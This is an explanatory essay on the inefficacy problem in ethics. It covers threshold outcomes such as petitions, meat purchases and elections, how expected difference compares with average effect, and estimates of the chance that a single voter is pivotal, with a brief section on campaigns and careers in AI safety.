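# Whether one contributor makes an expected difference to a threshold outcome

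## What is the inefficacy problem?

Some outcomes, such as those of elections, boycotts, strikes and petitions, change only when enough people contribute. The inefficacy problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about such outcomes. People together change the result, but no single contribution seems to change it, so it is hard to say what reason any one of them had to take part.

Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which opened for signatures on the UK Parliament's website on 29 April 2026, asked the government to make AI developers disclose the copyrighted works on which they train their models. Under the rules in UK Parliament's *How petitions work*, the government responds to a petition at 10,000 signatures. At 100,000, Parliament considers it for a debate and almost always holds one. The petition had 9,758 signatures on 7 August, according to the blog post *Less than 250 signatures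 still needed to protect creators’ rights* (2026), and had passed 10,000 by 12 August. The government responded on 27 August, promising to look at best practice on transparency but not promising the legal duty that Phelan wanted. The final count was 14,048, according to UK Parliament's page for the petition.

If any one of the people who signed had not done so, the count would have been 14,047. The government would still have responded, and the petition would still have fallen some 86,000 signatures short of a debate. At most, the response would have been delayed until the next signature came in. Yet the signatures together did produce the response, since the government would not have responded if 4,049 of those people had not signed.

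In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) describes the problem as one where people can avoid or reduce some serious harm if enough of them make a certain choice, but one person's making that choice on any given occasion does not seem to make a difference itself. Nye (2024) describes a parallel problem for benefits, where enough contributions produce a good outcome but each one seems unlikely to affect it. This version fits petitions better. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, gives voting, cutting carbon emissions and giving up meat as examples. Much of the philosophical dispute is about whether individual contributions are really as ineffective as they seem.

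The petition signer's complaint is that the government either responds or doesn't, and that it would have responded without her. Venkatesh picks out a few weaker thoughts that are easy to mistake for this one. One is that climate change will happen whatever any one person does, which is true, but there can still be more or less of it. Another is that global poverty is so vast that anything one person did would be tiny next to it, but helping one poor child get an education may do a great deal for that child, however many others go without. The petition signer's complaint is harder to answer because in both of these cases the contribution does something.

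The inefficacy problem arises even for people who are unselfish and would gladly contribute. This distinguishes it from the free-rider problem, which economists have long studied, where someone wants a shared benefit but would rather other people contributed to it. Someone can care only about the creators' cause, have a minute to spare, and still not see what difference spending that minute on the cause would make.

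### Why it matters what an act changes

Venkatesh observes that most people hold two beliefs that conflict in these cases: that we ought to join collective efforts to make things better, and that the difference an act would make is very important to whether we ought to do it. Nefsky explains why the second belief counts against joining. If things will go the same whether or not a person acts, the act is superfluous to the goal, however important the goal is.

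The tension is sharpest for consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge an act by how good its results are. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) starts with a case that such theories handle well. A factory owner releases poison into a stream, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. A consequentialist compares what happened with what would have happened if the owner had not released the poison. The girl would have lived, so the act was wrong. But when the same comparison is made for one signature out of 14,048, the outcome is the same with or without it, so a consequentialist has no grounds for recommending signing.

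The usual counterexamples to consequentialism involve harming somebody for the sake of a greater good. Kagan thinks a consequentialist may be untroubled by these, because the critic is insisting that something besides results matters, which the consequentialist denies. The consequentialist cannot give this response when people together cause harm, because there the objection is about results. Each act seems wrong because of the bad result of everyone's acting that way, yet the theory apparently cannot condemn any of the acts. Kagan therefore says that consequentialism here seems to fail "even by its own lights".

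Other theories do not obviously avoid the problem. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, notes that a single person who declines to cooperate in such cases also seems to violate nobody's rights, so an appeal to rights does not readily explain why that person should cooperate. Another familiar response is to ask, "what if everyone did that?" Kagan objects that this means condemning an act for what would happen if everyone did it, even when the act itself has no bad results. Anyone who thinks an act should be judged by its own consequences cannot accept this reasoning.

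The inefficacy problem arises when enough people would sign a petition if they saw a reason to, but each considers the case separately and finds none. Together they lose something they all wanted and could have had. Futility is not puzzling when the others would not sign anyway. If a petition has six signatures and everyone else has firmly decided to ignore it, the seventh person need not sign, and a theory that implies this is correct about that case.

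### Five terms

The *threshold* is the number of contributions at which the outcome changes. Phelan's petition had one threshold at 10,000 signatures for a response and another at 100,000 for a possible debate.

A contribution is *pivotal* if the outcome would have been different without it. One more signature is pivotal for the response if exactly 9,999 other people sign, but not if 14,047 others do. The order of signing doesn't matter. If the petition had closed on exactly 10,000, every signature would have been pivotal, because removing any one would have left 9,999. Kagan makes the same point about shoppers whose purchases prompt a butcher to reorder. Whether a purchase is pivotal depends on the size of the whole group, not on the shopper's place in the queue.

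The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £500, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of £5.

The *expected difference* is the expected value of contributing minus the expected value of not contributing. Suppose that a government response would be worth £1 million to creators, and that one person's signature would raise the chance of getting it from 40% to 40.01%. Ignoring the minute it takes to sign, the expected value is £400,100 if they sign and £400,000 if they don't, so the expected difference is £100. Venkatesh gives the example of a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers. Pulling the trigger while aiming at someone will probably harm nobody, but if a shot would be fatal, the expected difference is one-sixth of a death.

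The *average effect* is the total effect of all the contributions divided by their number. If the response was worth £1 million and 14,048 people signed, the average effect was about £71.

The average effect is not always the difference each person made. In the petition, removing any one signature would have removed none of the value. Kagan borrows another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. The average effect is five lives each. If the fifth person credited herself with those five lives, she would have reason to stay with the group even when she could leave and save one other person who would otherwise die. But if she leaves, the other four still save the 25, and she saves one more.

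### The fishing village and the darkened sky

How can many acts together do harm when no single one of them seems to? Kagan finds two ways it might happen.

A village lives off the fish in a small lake. As long as each fisher keeps to a fixed catch, the stock replaces itself indefinitely. One fish more or less seems to make no difference to whether the stock can recover, but if several dozen people each take one extra fish, the population crashes and everybody suffers. Each of them can say, apparently truly, that the population would have crashed even if they had not taken their extra fish. The stock recovers fully as long as the number of extra fish taken stays within some threshold, and collapses if the number exceeds it. The fishers don't know where that threshold is, whereas people signing a petition can see both the current count and the total they need.

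The other case concerns factories with very tall smokestacks. Their smoke is harmless to health, but it darkens the sky. Winds scatter it so widely that no person ever has more than one particle from any one factory in view. With enough factories, the skies turn gloomy and grey, and people enjoy their lives less. Removing one factory would remove at most one particle from each person's view, which nobody could notice. This is an imperceptible-difference case. Every factory changes the amount of smoke in the air, whereas most of the extra fish don't change the lake's capacity to recover. But what matters morally about the smoke is how the sky looks to people, and no single factory seems to change that at all. In Kagan's other main example, which has the same form, a thousand people each add an undetectable amount of current to a machine that tortures someone.

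The two mechanisms call for different treatment. The standard reply to the inefficacy problem is that even a small chance of being pivotal can be worth acting on. A fisher who takes one extra fish has such a chance. A factory owner, however, seems to have no chance of making the sky look worse to anyone, so the reply doesn't apply unless, as Kagan goes on to argue, the case is misdescribed.

Real cases can be hard to classify. Kagan also describes a version of the smokestacks in which the particles are toxic and each person takes in at most one molecule from any one plant. The body might tolerate the toxin up to a certain number of molecules and fall ill at the next, so this could be a threshold case like the lake, even though it sounds like a case of imperceptible differences. Kagan suspects that many cases described as involving imperceptible differences are really threshold cases, and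 that many others mix the two.

### The question in AI safety

People deciding whether to join a campaign on AI policy sometimes face the problem explicitly. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *March to Stop Superintelligence* calls for an international treaty banning artificial superintelligence, meaning machines substantially smarter than any human. It asks supporters to pledge to march in Washington. Organizers will schedule the march only if 100,000 people pledge, and by May 2026, 1,056 had. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tells prospective marchers that they can be sure their presence will count because 100,000 others must also pledge. The condition spares them from marching in a small crowd, but it does not make any of them pivotal, because once 100,000 others have pledged, the march will go ahead with or without the next person.

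A bill must pass several thresholds before its supporters get the outcome they want. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI. A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 members of the two Houses of Parliament had asked the government to support the British bill, and that the government had declined. A constituent who writes to an MP about the bill is one of many correspondents, and the MP has only one of 650 votes.

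The threshold is harder to identify in AI safety research, where success may depend on people doing enough research in time, but nobody knows how much is enough. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by someone considering such a career, takes a 10% chance that the research community averts a disaster that would otherwise happen and divides it by the number of people expected in the field. This gives the average effect per person. A commenter objected that one more person should be expected to add less than the average, because a field of 500 seems to have well over half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of success and 500 would have had 7%. The average effect is then 0.01 percentage points per researcher, but the second 500 add only 0.006 points each. Someone deciding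 whether to become the thousandth researcher needs an estimate of the expected difference one more person makes, which the average does not provide.

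## How does a small chance of tipping the outcome give an act value?

People act on small chances when enough is at stake. Norcross (2004), in *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, observes that the life jackets on a given plane have far less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving anyone in a given week. Yet passengers would be outraged to learn that an airline had knowingly flown the plane without working ones. The standard reply to the inefficacy problem values contributions in the same way, multiplying the chance of tipping the outcome by how much is at stake.

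### The formula

Suppose an outcome is worth V and comes about if at least T people contribute. Let X be the number of other people who contribute. If X is T or more, the outcome comes about anyway. If X is T − 2 or less, the outcome fails even with one more contribution. An extra contribution matters only if X is exactly T − 1, and then it secures the whole of V. So

expected difference = V × P(X = T − 1)

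where P(X = T − 1) is the probability that exactly T − 1 other people contribute. If contributing has a cost, such as a minute of the contributor's time, it is worth doing when the expected difference exceeds that cost. When people together cause a harm, V is negative.

When there are several thresholds, an act's expected difference is the sum, over all of them, of the value of reaching the threshold times the chance that the act tips it. For signing Phelan's petition, this was the value of a government response times the chance that exactly 9,999 others would sign, plus the value of a likely debate times the chance that exactly 99,999 others would.

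The formula assumes that one person's contribution doesn't affect how many others contribute. If it leads others to contribute too, the chance of tipping the outcome can be higher. Suppose a petition needs 600 signatures, and one supporter would bring along two friends who would not otherwise sign. Her decision settles the outcome if 597, 598 or 599 other people would have signed anyway, which is roughly three times as likely as exactly 599.

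The chance of tipping the outcome has to be multiplied by the outcome's value, however small that chance is. The blog post *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) uses "rounding to zero" for the mistake of treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance. If the outcome is worth £1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of being pivotal is worth £1, which may outweigh a minute's effort.

### Why the individual effects add up to the total

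Write v(k) for the value of the result when k people contribute. The difference between nobody's contributing and n people's contributing is then

v(n) − v(0) = [v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(n) − v(n − 1)]

Each bracket is the effect of one more contribution, given a certain number of others. Every term between v(0) and v(n) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If five people sign a petition that needs three signatures, the five brackets are 0, 0, V, 0 and 0, which add up to V.

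If n contributions together change the result, at least one of them must make a difference when added to those before it. Nobody can consistently hold that 10,000 signatures produce a response and that one more signature would make no difference however many others there were. Gibbard made this argument in his 1971 dissertation, *Utilitarianism and Coordination*, in a passage that Budolfson quotes. His example is people who cheat on a shared gas supply, each adding a little to the strain on it. If n cheats together cause a calamity, at least one cheat must do harm given some number of other cheats.

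Each bracket is the difference in value between two possible situations, not a particular person's share of the result. If all five people sign the petition that needs three, nobody is pivotal, although the brackets still add up to V. The bracket that equals V applies when exactly two others sign, which did not happen. The telescoping sum therefore proves that a contribution could matter, but not how likely this is.

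Judging the whole series by its first bracket is also a mistake, which *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* lists as the "first-increment" fallacy. One signature on an otherwise empty petition achieves nothing, but that doesn't show that the 10,000th achieves nothing. Norcross writes that if only one person gave up chicken, the poultry industry would not respond. Budolfson reads this as an admission that one person's giving up chicken has an expected effect of zero. But Norcross's claim describes only the first bracket, where nobody else gives up chicken, and the expected effect depends on all the brackets.

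The sum works only for a finite number of people. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), Hedden imagines infinitely many people, each with a switch. Everyone goes to heaven if finitely many people flip their switches, and to hell if infinitely many do. One more flip cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so each flip has zero effect, even though infinitely many together send everyone to hell. Hedden considers such cases too strange to undermine the argument in ordinary life.

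### When the expected difference equals the average effect

Suppose N people could contribute, including the one who is deciding. The number of others who contribute can be anything from 0 to N − 1, which makes N possibilities, and each of them goes with one bracket in the sum. If all these numbers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N. The expected difference is then

(1/N) × [v(N) − v(0)]

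This is the average effect when everybody contributes. It holds for any number of thresholds, wherever they are.

For a single threshold T at a known place, equality between the two quantities requires only that the chance of exactly T − 1 others contributing is 1/N, whatever the chances of the other totals. For the two to be equal wherever the threshold lies, every possible number of other contributors must be equally likely.

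Not knowing the threshold can give an act a chance of tipping the outcome, just as not knowing what other people will do can. In the fishing village, the stock crashes if people take too many extra fish. Suppose one fisher knows that exactly 40 others have each taken an extra fish, but thinks the crash is equally likely to come at any number from 1 to 100. Taking one more causes the crash only if the threshold is 41, so the chance is 1 in 100. The chance would be the same if 70 others had taken a fish.

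Hedden points out that the threshold and the number of contributors might be correlated, so it isn't quite enough to be ignorant of each number separately. For example, a campaign might always set its target at twice the number of signatures it expects. A supporter who knows nothing else about it may think every target and every turnout equally likely, yet be confident that the two will be far apart. Her chance of being pivotal is then much less than 1/N. Hedden sees little reason to expect such a correlation in the market for chicken, where many producers operate independently and none controls the total.

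Gibbard calculated the average effect of a gas cheat by dividing the likely total effect of a large number of cheats, n, by n. His condition was that the system was likely to be under strain even if everybody cooperated. Without some such condition, a cheat might know that the system had plenty of spare capacity, and the average would not indicate the effect of one more cheat.

### Singer's and Norcross's chickens

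The best-known versions of the argument concern meat. In *Animal Liberation*, Singer assumed that each new vegetarian reduces demand and therefore the number of animals that farmers breed. Critics replied that one customer among millions has too small an effect for anyone to say this, and Singer (1980) began *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism* by conceding the point.

But a large number of vegetarians must make a difference, so there must be thresholds somewhere. Singer suggested that perhaps every 10,000 vegetarians mean one fewer chicken unit of 20,000 birds. People who don't know whether their own decision will take demand across a threshold can say either that each vegetarian spares ten chickens a year, or that one vegetarian in 10,000 makes the difference that spares 100,000. (The figures fit together if a unit raises five flocks a year.) A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much they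 add to pleasure and reduce suffering, values a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds as much as the certainty of sparing ten.

Norcross supposes that the United States has 250 million chicken eaters, each eating 25 chickens a year. If all of them stopped, farms would raise about 6.25 billion fewer birds annually. Norcross then supposes that the industry responds only when 10,000 people have given up chicken, by breeding 250,000 fewer birds a year. One person who gives up has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that reduction, and

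1/10,000 × 250,000 = 25 chickens a year

which is exactly the number that person would have eaten.

Singer and Norcross both say they do not know the real size of the threshold. On their assumptions it doesn't matter, because the size cancels out. If the industry responded only to groups of 20,000 rather than 10,000, each person would have half the chance of triggering a reduction twice as large. The argument does require that the chance be 1 in 10,000 when the threshold is 10,000 people. Norcross allows one exception, which is that the chance is zero if it is certain that fewer than 10,000 people will ever give up chicken.

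Norcross adds that even people who are not pivotal may bring the next reduction forward. Suppose 10,000 people give up chicken each year at a steady rate, so that the industry cuts production once a year. One extra convert makes the next cut happen one ten-thousandth of a year sooner, or about 53 minutes. Each cut lowers production by 250,000 birds a year, so starting it 53 minutes sooner spares 25 birds. In this example the convert is certain to spare them, so the argument no longer depends on a small chance, but it does depend on the number of converts continuing to grow.

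### Kagan's butcher

Kagan works out the argument in more detail for a single shop. Chickens come in crates of 25, and the butcher orders another crate after every 25 sales. As a first approximation, 24 out of every 25 buyers make no difference, and the other one causes farms to raise and slaughter 25 more chickens. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the shop has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is one chicken's suffering. Kagan assumes that this harm outweighs the shopper's loss of one chicken dinner. If so, the shopper should not buy the chicken.

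Kagan then corrects the story, because a buyer's place in the queue matters no more than the order of signatures on a petition. Suppose that 67 people buy chickens. The butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two if only 66 people had bought one, so none of the 67 is pivotal. This includes the 50th person in the queue, whose purchase prompted the second order, because the next buyer would have prompted it if that person had gone home. With 75 buyers, all 75 are pivotal, because the butcher orders three crates and would have ordered only two if any one of them had stayed away.

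So the shopper needs to know the chance that the day's total, including her own purchase, will be a multiple of 25. If she has no special information, a total of 75 is just as likely as 74 or 76, and one total in every 25 is a multiple of 25. The chance is therefore still 1 in 25 and the expected harm is still one chicken, although the correction changes who is pivotal on a given day.

The number 25 is also made up. Kagan argues that a butcher who wants to avoid both running out and throwing away spoiled stock will order roughly as many chickens as have been sold since the last order. If the butcher orders T chickens after every T sales, each purchase has a 1/T chance of triggering an order of T chickens, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

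The argument depends on the shopper not knowing whether a purchase will trigger a reorder. Kagan imagines a shopper who learns from a reliable source that the shop reorders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. A 67th purchase would not trigger a reorder, so it would harm no chicken, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist then has no objection to it, leaving aside any influence on other shoppers. In reality nobody has such exact information, though Budolfson objects that people often know enough about supply chains to make the chance of making a difference much lower than Kagan assumes.

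Kagan also gives a general formula for a case with one threshold, and as printed it contains a slip. In it, n people act, B is the size of the total harm they cause and g is their total benefit, which they share equally. The printed expected value of one act is

(1/n)(B + g/n) + ((n − 1)/n)(0 + g/n) = g/n + B/n

The printed formula gives a positive value, although Kagan says that the value is negative because B is greater than g. The harm, B, should have a minus sign, which makes the result (g − B)/n. If 1,000 people together do 5,000 units of harm and 2,000 units of good, the printed formula gives each act a value of +7, and the corrected one gives −3. As with the queue at the butcher's, 1/n also has to be reinterpreted as the chance that the total lands exactly on the threshold, because all n people are pivotal if it does.

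### Why many thresholds are easier than one

Kagan's assumption is easier to satisfy for the butcher's shop than for a petition with a single target, because the shop has a threshold at every multiple of 25. The assumption holds if multiples of 25 are no more likely than the totals around them, even if the shopper doesn't think ten buyers are as likely as a thousand.

Suppose she has a fairly good forecast of the total, a normal distribution (bell curve) with a standard deviation of ten buyers. The total then has about a two-thirds chance of being within ten of the forecast's centre. Wherever that centre is, the chance that the total is a multiple of 25 is between about 3.7% and 4.3%, compared with 4% if she knew nothing about the total. Only a considerably more precise forecast would change that chance much.

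Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, reach a similar result for beef. They imagine that the burger chain In-N-Out slaughters its own cattle and rounds up to a whole number of animals each day. One steer makes 4,560 burgers if there is no waste. Having one fewer customer therefore has a 1 in 4,560 chance of reducing the number of steers slaughtered by one, whether the chain has ten thousand customers or ten million.

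A chicken feeds only two or three people, while a burger contains only 1/4,560 of a steer, so buying a chicken sandwich is far more likely to cause an animal's death than buying a burger. Some find it odd that the moral verdict should depend so heavily on the size of the animal, but it would be stranger if buying a burger had the same expected effect as buying half a chicken.

Aylsworth and Pham also say that someone who eats one of these burgers every Friday for thirty years is highly unlikely ever to affect a steer, but their own model suggests otherwise. Thirty years of Fridays is about 1,560 burgers, and 1,560 separate chances of 1 in 4,560 give a 29% chance of affecting at least one steer. Waste would raise that chance, because each steer would then make fewer burgers. Aylsworth and Pham are right, however, that the argument cannot support a general rule against buying meat without facts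 about the animals, the supply chain and what the buyer would eat instead.

The argument can succeed even if the expected harm is below the average. Hedden notes that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating 100 chickens, buying one would be wrong even if it caused an expected increase of only about 0.01 chickens.

### A petition that needs 600 signatures

Results vary much more when there is a single threshold. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 members, and its petition will succeed if at least 600 sign. Success would be worth £1 million to the people it helps, and signing takes a minute that the member values at 20p. If all 1,000 signed, the average effect would be £1,000 per signature. A member deciding whether to sign needs to estimate the chance that exactly 599 of the other 999 will sign.

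If she thinks every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, her chance of tipping the outcome is 1 in 1,000 and the expected difference is £1,000, the same as the average effect.

Now suppose she has a forecast that 590 others will sign, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 50. For a forecast μ and a standard deviation σ, the chance of exactly 599 is approximately

1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(599 − μ)²/(2σ²))

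The first part is the chance of a total exactly at the forecast, which is about 0.00798 when σ is 50. The second part reduces that chance more the further 599 is from the forecast. With a forecast of 590, the gap is nine signatures, or 0.18 standard deviations, so the reduction is less than 2%. The chance of a total of exactly 599 is therefore about 0.00785, or 1 in 127, which makes the expected difference about £7,850.

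With a forecast of 300, the gap is 299 signatures, or nearly six standard deviations. This divides the chance of tipping the outcome by about 58 million, leaving about 1 in 7 billion. The expected difference falls to about a hundredth of a penny.

| Forecast of other signatures | Chance of being pivotal | Expected difference |
|---|---|---|
| Every total equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | £1,000 |
| 590, standard deviation 50 | about 1 in 127 | about £7,850 |
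| 300, standard deviation 50 | about 1 in 7 billion | about 0.01p |
| 300, standard deviation 100 | about 1 in 22,000 | about £46 |

The average effect of everybody's signing is £1,000 in every row. The expected difference is nearly eight times that when the forecast is close to the threshold, and almost nothing when the forecast is far from it. The chances of all the possible totals must add up to 1, so a forecast that gives totals near 590 a chance above 1 in 1,000 must give other totals a lower chance.

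Confidence that the threshold will be met reduces the expected difference from signing as much as equal confidence that it won't. A forecast of 898 is as far above 599 as 300 is below it, so it gives the same 1 in 7 billion chance of tipping the outcome. With a standard deviation of 50, signing is worth the minute it takes, valued at 20p, if the forecast is between about 370 and 830.

Nye, Youngman and Williams argue in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits* (2024) that a person's reason to contribute should be proportional in strength to the expected benefit. If a member has time to sign only one of two equally valuable petitions, then on their view the reason to sign the one with the forecast of 590 is nearly eight times as strong as the reason to sign the one where every total is equally likely. The average effect would give the member no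 reason to prefer either petition.

The last row of the table shows that the chance of being pivotal depends on the spread of the forecast as well as its centre. Doubling the standard deviation from 50 to 100 raises the chance from 1 in 7 billion to 1 in 22,000, and models of elections can disagree widely for the same reason. A little doubt about the whole forecast also matters. Suppose the member is 99% sure of the forecast of 300 with a standard deviation of 50, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worthless and every total is equally likely. Her chance of being pivotal is then about 1 in 100,000. The expected difference is £10, fifty times the cost of signing, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the forecast is worthless.

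## How likely is one voter to be pivotal?

Elections are the best-measured thresholds, because officials publish the vote totals and pollsters estimate them in advance. Yet a small change in assumptions can greatly change the estimated chance that one voter is pivotal. In one widely used model of an electorate the size of America's, that chance is about 1 in 14,000 if the race is exactly even, and less than 1 in 10^2,659 if each voter leans very slightly towards the same candidate.

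With two candidates, a vote matters if the other votes are tied, because it turns a tie into a win, or if the voter's candidate is one vote behind, because it turns a loss into a tie. If a coin toss settles ties, either change is worth half as much as changing the winner outright.

### Voters as coin tosses

The model treats each vote as an independent toss of the same coin. If the coin is fair and n other people vote, the chance of an exact tie is approximately

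√(2/(πn)), or about 0.8/√n

so an electorate four times as large halves the chance. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, puts it at 1 in 1,250 for 500,000 voters, but the formula gives about 1 in 886. The figure of 1 in 1,250 belongs to an electorate of a million. Barnett's appendix has the right probability, 0.0011284, and goes wrong only in converting it.

In *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan modeled each voter as a slightly biased coin to argue that a single vote is worth almost nothing. In his example, 122,293,322 people vote, as in the 2004 presidential election, and each has a 50.5% chance of supporting a candidate whose victory would be worth $33 billion to the public. A vote for that candidate then has an expected value of $4.77 × 10^−2650. Barnett points out that if the chance were 50% instead, the same vote would be worth more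 than $1 million.

Over 122 million independent tosses, random variation averages out almost completely. The favourite's total has a standard deviation of about 5,500 votes, which is less than 0.005% of the electorate. At 50.5%, the forecast is about 611,000 votes above half, or 111 standard deviations, so a tie is almost impossible under the model. At 50%, the forecast's very tall, narrow peak is exactly at the threshold. Both results assume that somebody knows the vote share to within a few thousandths of a percentage point before anyone votes.

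Nobody knows a candidate's expected vote share as precisely as Brennan assumes. Barnett calculates that, on Brennan's assumptions, a candidate polling at 49.5% has less than a 1 in 10^2,652 chance of winning or tying. Even with only 500,000 voters, the chance is below one in a trillion, but real candidates who are one point behind in the polls often win.

Real votes don't average out like coin tosses because a scandal or a recession moves many voters together, and a poll can miss a whole group of voters. Allowing for uncertainty about the coin's bias greatly changes the estimated chance of a tie. Ord (2023), in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, suggests letting the bias be anything from 40% to 60%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the chance of a tie is about 5/n, or 1 in 24 million for Brennan's electorate. If the forecast is instead still 50.5% but has a standard deviation of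 two percentage points, the chance is about 1 in 6 million, and a vote for the $33 billion candidate is worth about $2,600.

Brennan defended the formula against the statistician Andrew Gelman in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012). He said that the formula came from a 1993 book by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, that most papers on the subject used something similar, and that Gelman had not explained where they went wrong. Barnett's figures for the trailing candidate now explain this. Brennan also said that the book has a separate argument against a duty to vote, and that its other main claim, that people who do vote have a duty to vote well, would be easier to defend if single votes turned out to matter more.

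### Two lower bounds

Ord's bound applies to a two-candidate race decided by a simple majority in a single count. Its only substantive assumption is that the forecast of the vote share is unimodal, so it doesn't need a model of how individuals vote.

Suppose that n other people vote, where n is even. The forecast gives a probability to each possible total for one candidate, from 0 to n. Since the forecast has only one peak, there is at least one side of the halfway point on which the probabilities never fall as the totals get closer to half. No total on that side is more likely than a tie. The side contains n/2 totals, and one of the two candidates wins at all of them, so together they have a probability of at least p, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as their average:

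chance of a tie ≥ p ÷ (n/2) = 2p/n

In an even race, each voter therefore has at least a 1/n chance of being pivotal. The bound is 1/(5n) if the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, and 1/(50n) if the underdog has a 1% chance. Ord extends the argument to votes that need a larger majority. If the required share of the vote is m, the bound is p/(mn), where p is now the chance of the less likely result. For example, if a proposal needs two-thirds of 300,000 votes and has a 20% chance of passing, each voter has at least a 1 in a million chance of being pivotal.

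Barnett, working independently, reached a bound five times as high by adding an assumption about upsets. In Barnett's example, a million other people are certain to vote. Daisy leads Donald in the polls, but Donald has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett makes two assumptions:

- Daisy is at least as likely to get exactly half of the other votes as to get any particular smaller share.
- If Daisy fails to get a majority, there is at least a 50% chance that she finishes within ten percentage points of Donald.

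There is at least a 10% chance that Daisy fails to get a majority, so by the second assumption there is at least a 5% chance that she gets between 45% and 50% of the vote. That range contains 50,000 possible totals. By the first assumption, a tie is at least as likely as any of the others, so its chance is at least 5% ÷ 50,000, or 1 in a million. For a large electorate of N citizens and an upset with probability u, the same steps give

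chance of being pivotal ≥ (u/2) ÷ (N/20) = 10u/N

The first assumption is weaker than Ord's, since it doesn't restrict the forecast's shape above 50%. To support the second, Barnett looked at the twelve US Senate races from 2010 to 2018 in which the leader in the polls lost. In eleven of them, the leader came within ten points. Twelve races is a small sample, but the argument holds even if only half of such losses are that narrow.

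With a million other voters, the two bounds are:

| Underdog's chance of winning | Ord's bound | Barnett's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million |

These are minimums, and the true chance in a close race can be many times higher.

Barnett uses the bound to defend voting by people who give everyone's interests equal weight. Two conditions are enough to make it worthwhile. The *stakes condition* is that the average benefit per citizen of electing the better candidate, b, is more than twice the cost of voting, c. The *chances condition* is that the chance of being pivotal, d, is at least 1/N. Electing the better candidate is worth bN in total, and a pivotal vote secures half of that, so

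expected difference = ½ × bN × d ≥ ½b > c

A larger electorate lowers the chance of being pivotal, but it also increases the number of people who benefit, and the two effects cancel out. In Brennan's example, the candidate is worth about $270 per voter, so a 1/N chance of being pivotal makes a vote worth about $135.

Barnett doesn't claim that the stakes are always high enough, since two candidates may have similar policies, or one may help rural voters as much as the other helps urban ones. But the US government raises about $10,000 per citizen in taxes each year, so electing a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently would be worth $500 per citizen. The argument also assumes that the voter can tell which candidate is better and that tiny chances should count in full. Critics dispute both assumptions.

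### How often elections turn on one vote

Election records provide a check that doesn't depend on a forecast. Mulligan and Hunter (2003), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, found that one in every 89,000 votes in US congressional elections, and one in every 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. One-vote margins were more frequent in smaller elections.

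These figures are proportions of votes, not elections. Every vote for a candidate who wins by one vote is pivotal, so a single race for Congress can add tens of thousands of pivotal votes to the count. The congressional figure could therefore come from very few races.

Small electorates still sometimes produce one-vote margins. Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026) reported that four people had just won seats in the New Hampshire House of Representatives by one vote each. In a much larger race that month, for the US Senate in Mississippi, the margin was 5,611 votes on 12 November, the day after news organizations called the race (Higham, 2026, *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*).

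A common objection is that one vote never decides a large election. This can seem to follow from how very close elections are settled. In the closest Senate race on record, in New Hampshire in 1974, Louis Wyman first appeared to have beaten John Durkin by 355 votes. A recount put Durkin ahead by ten, and another put Wyman ahead by two. After a Senate panel had spent weeks examining ballots, the state held a new election, and Durkin won by 27,000 votes. Brennan notes that when a large election is very close, lawyers, judges or officials may end up deciding it.

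But an unreliable count only spreads a vote's effect over more margins. Suppose a candidate who is 500 votes behind on the first count has no chance of being declared the winner, one who is 500 ahead is certain to be, and the chance rises evenly in between. One more vote then adds a thousandth to the candidate's chance at each of 1,000 margins. With a perfect count, the vote would have its whole effect at or next to a tie. If all those margins are about equally likely, the expected difference is about the same in both cases. Ord gives a similar answer, based on earlier work by Gelman and others.

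### Two stages and safe seats

In American presidential elections, nearly all states give all their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state, and a majority of electoral votes wins the presidency. A voter is therefore pivotal only if their state is tied and its electoral votes would decide the national result.

*What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates both chances for the 2008 election. It uses 10,000 simulated elections based on polls available on 24 October, with forecasting errors that could affect many states at once. For each state, it counts the simulations in which the state's electoral votes would settle the result, then estimates the chance of a tie in the state in those simulations. It adapts the approach of *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998),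 which argues that forecasts can give useful probabilities even for events nobody has yet observed.

A randomly chosen voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of being pivotal. That is roughly twice 1/n, where n is the number of voters (about 130 million). The chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, but closer to 1 in a billion in New York, California and Texas.

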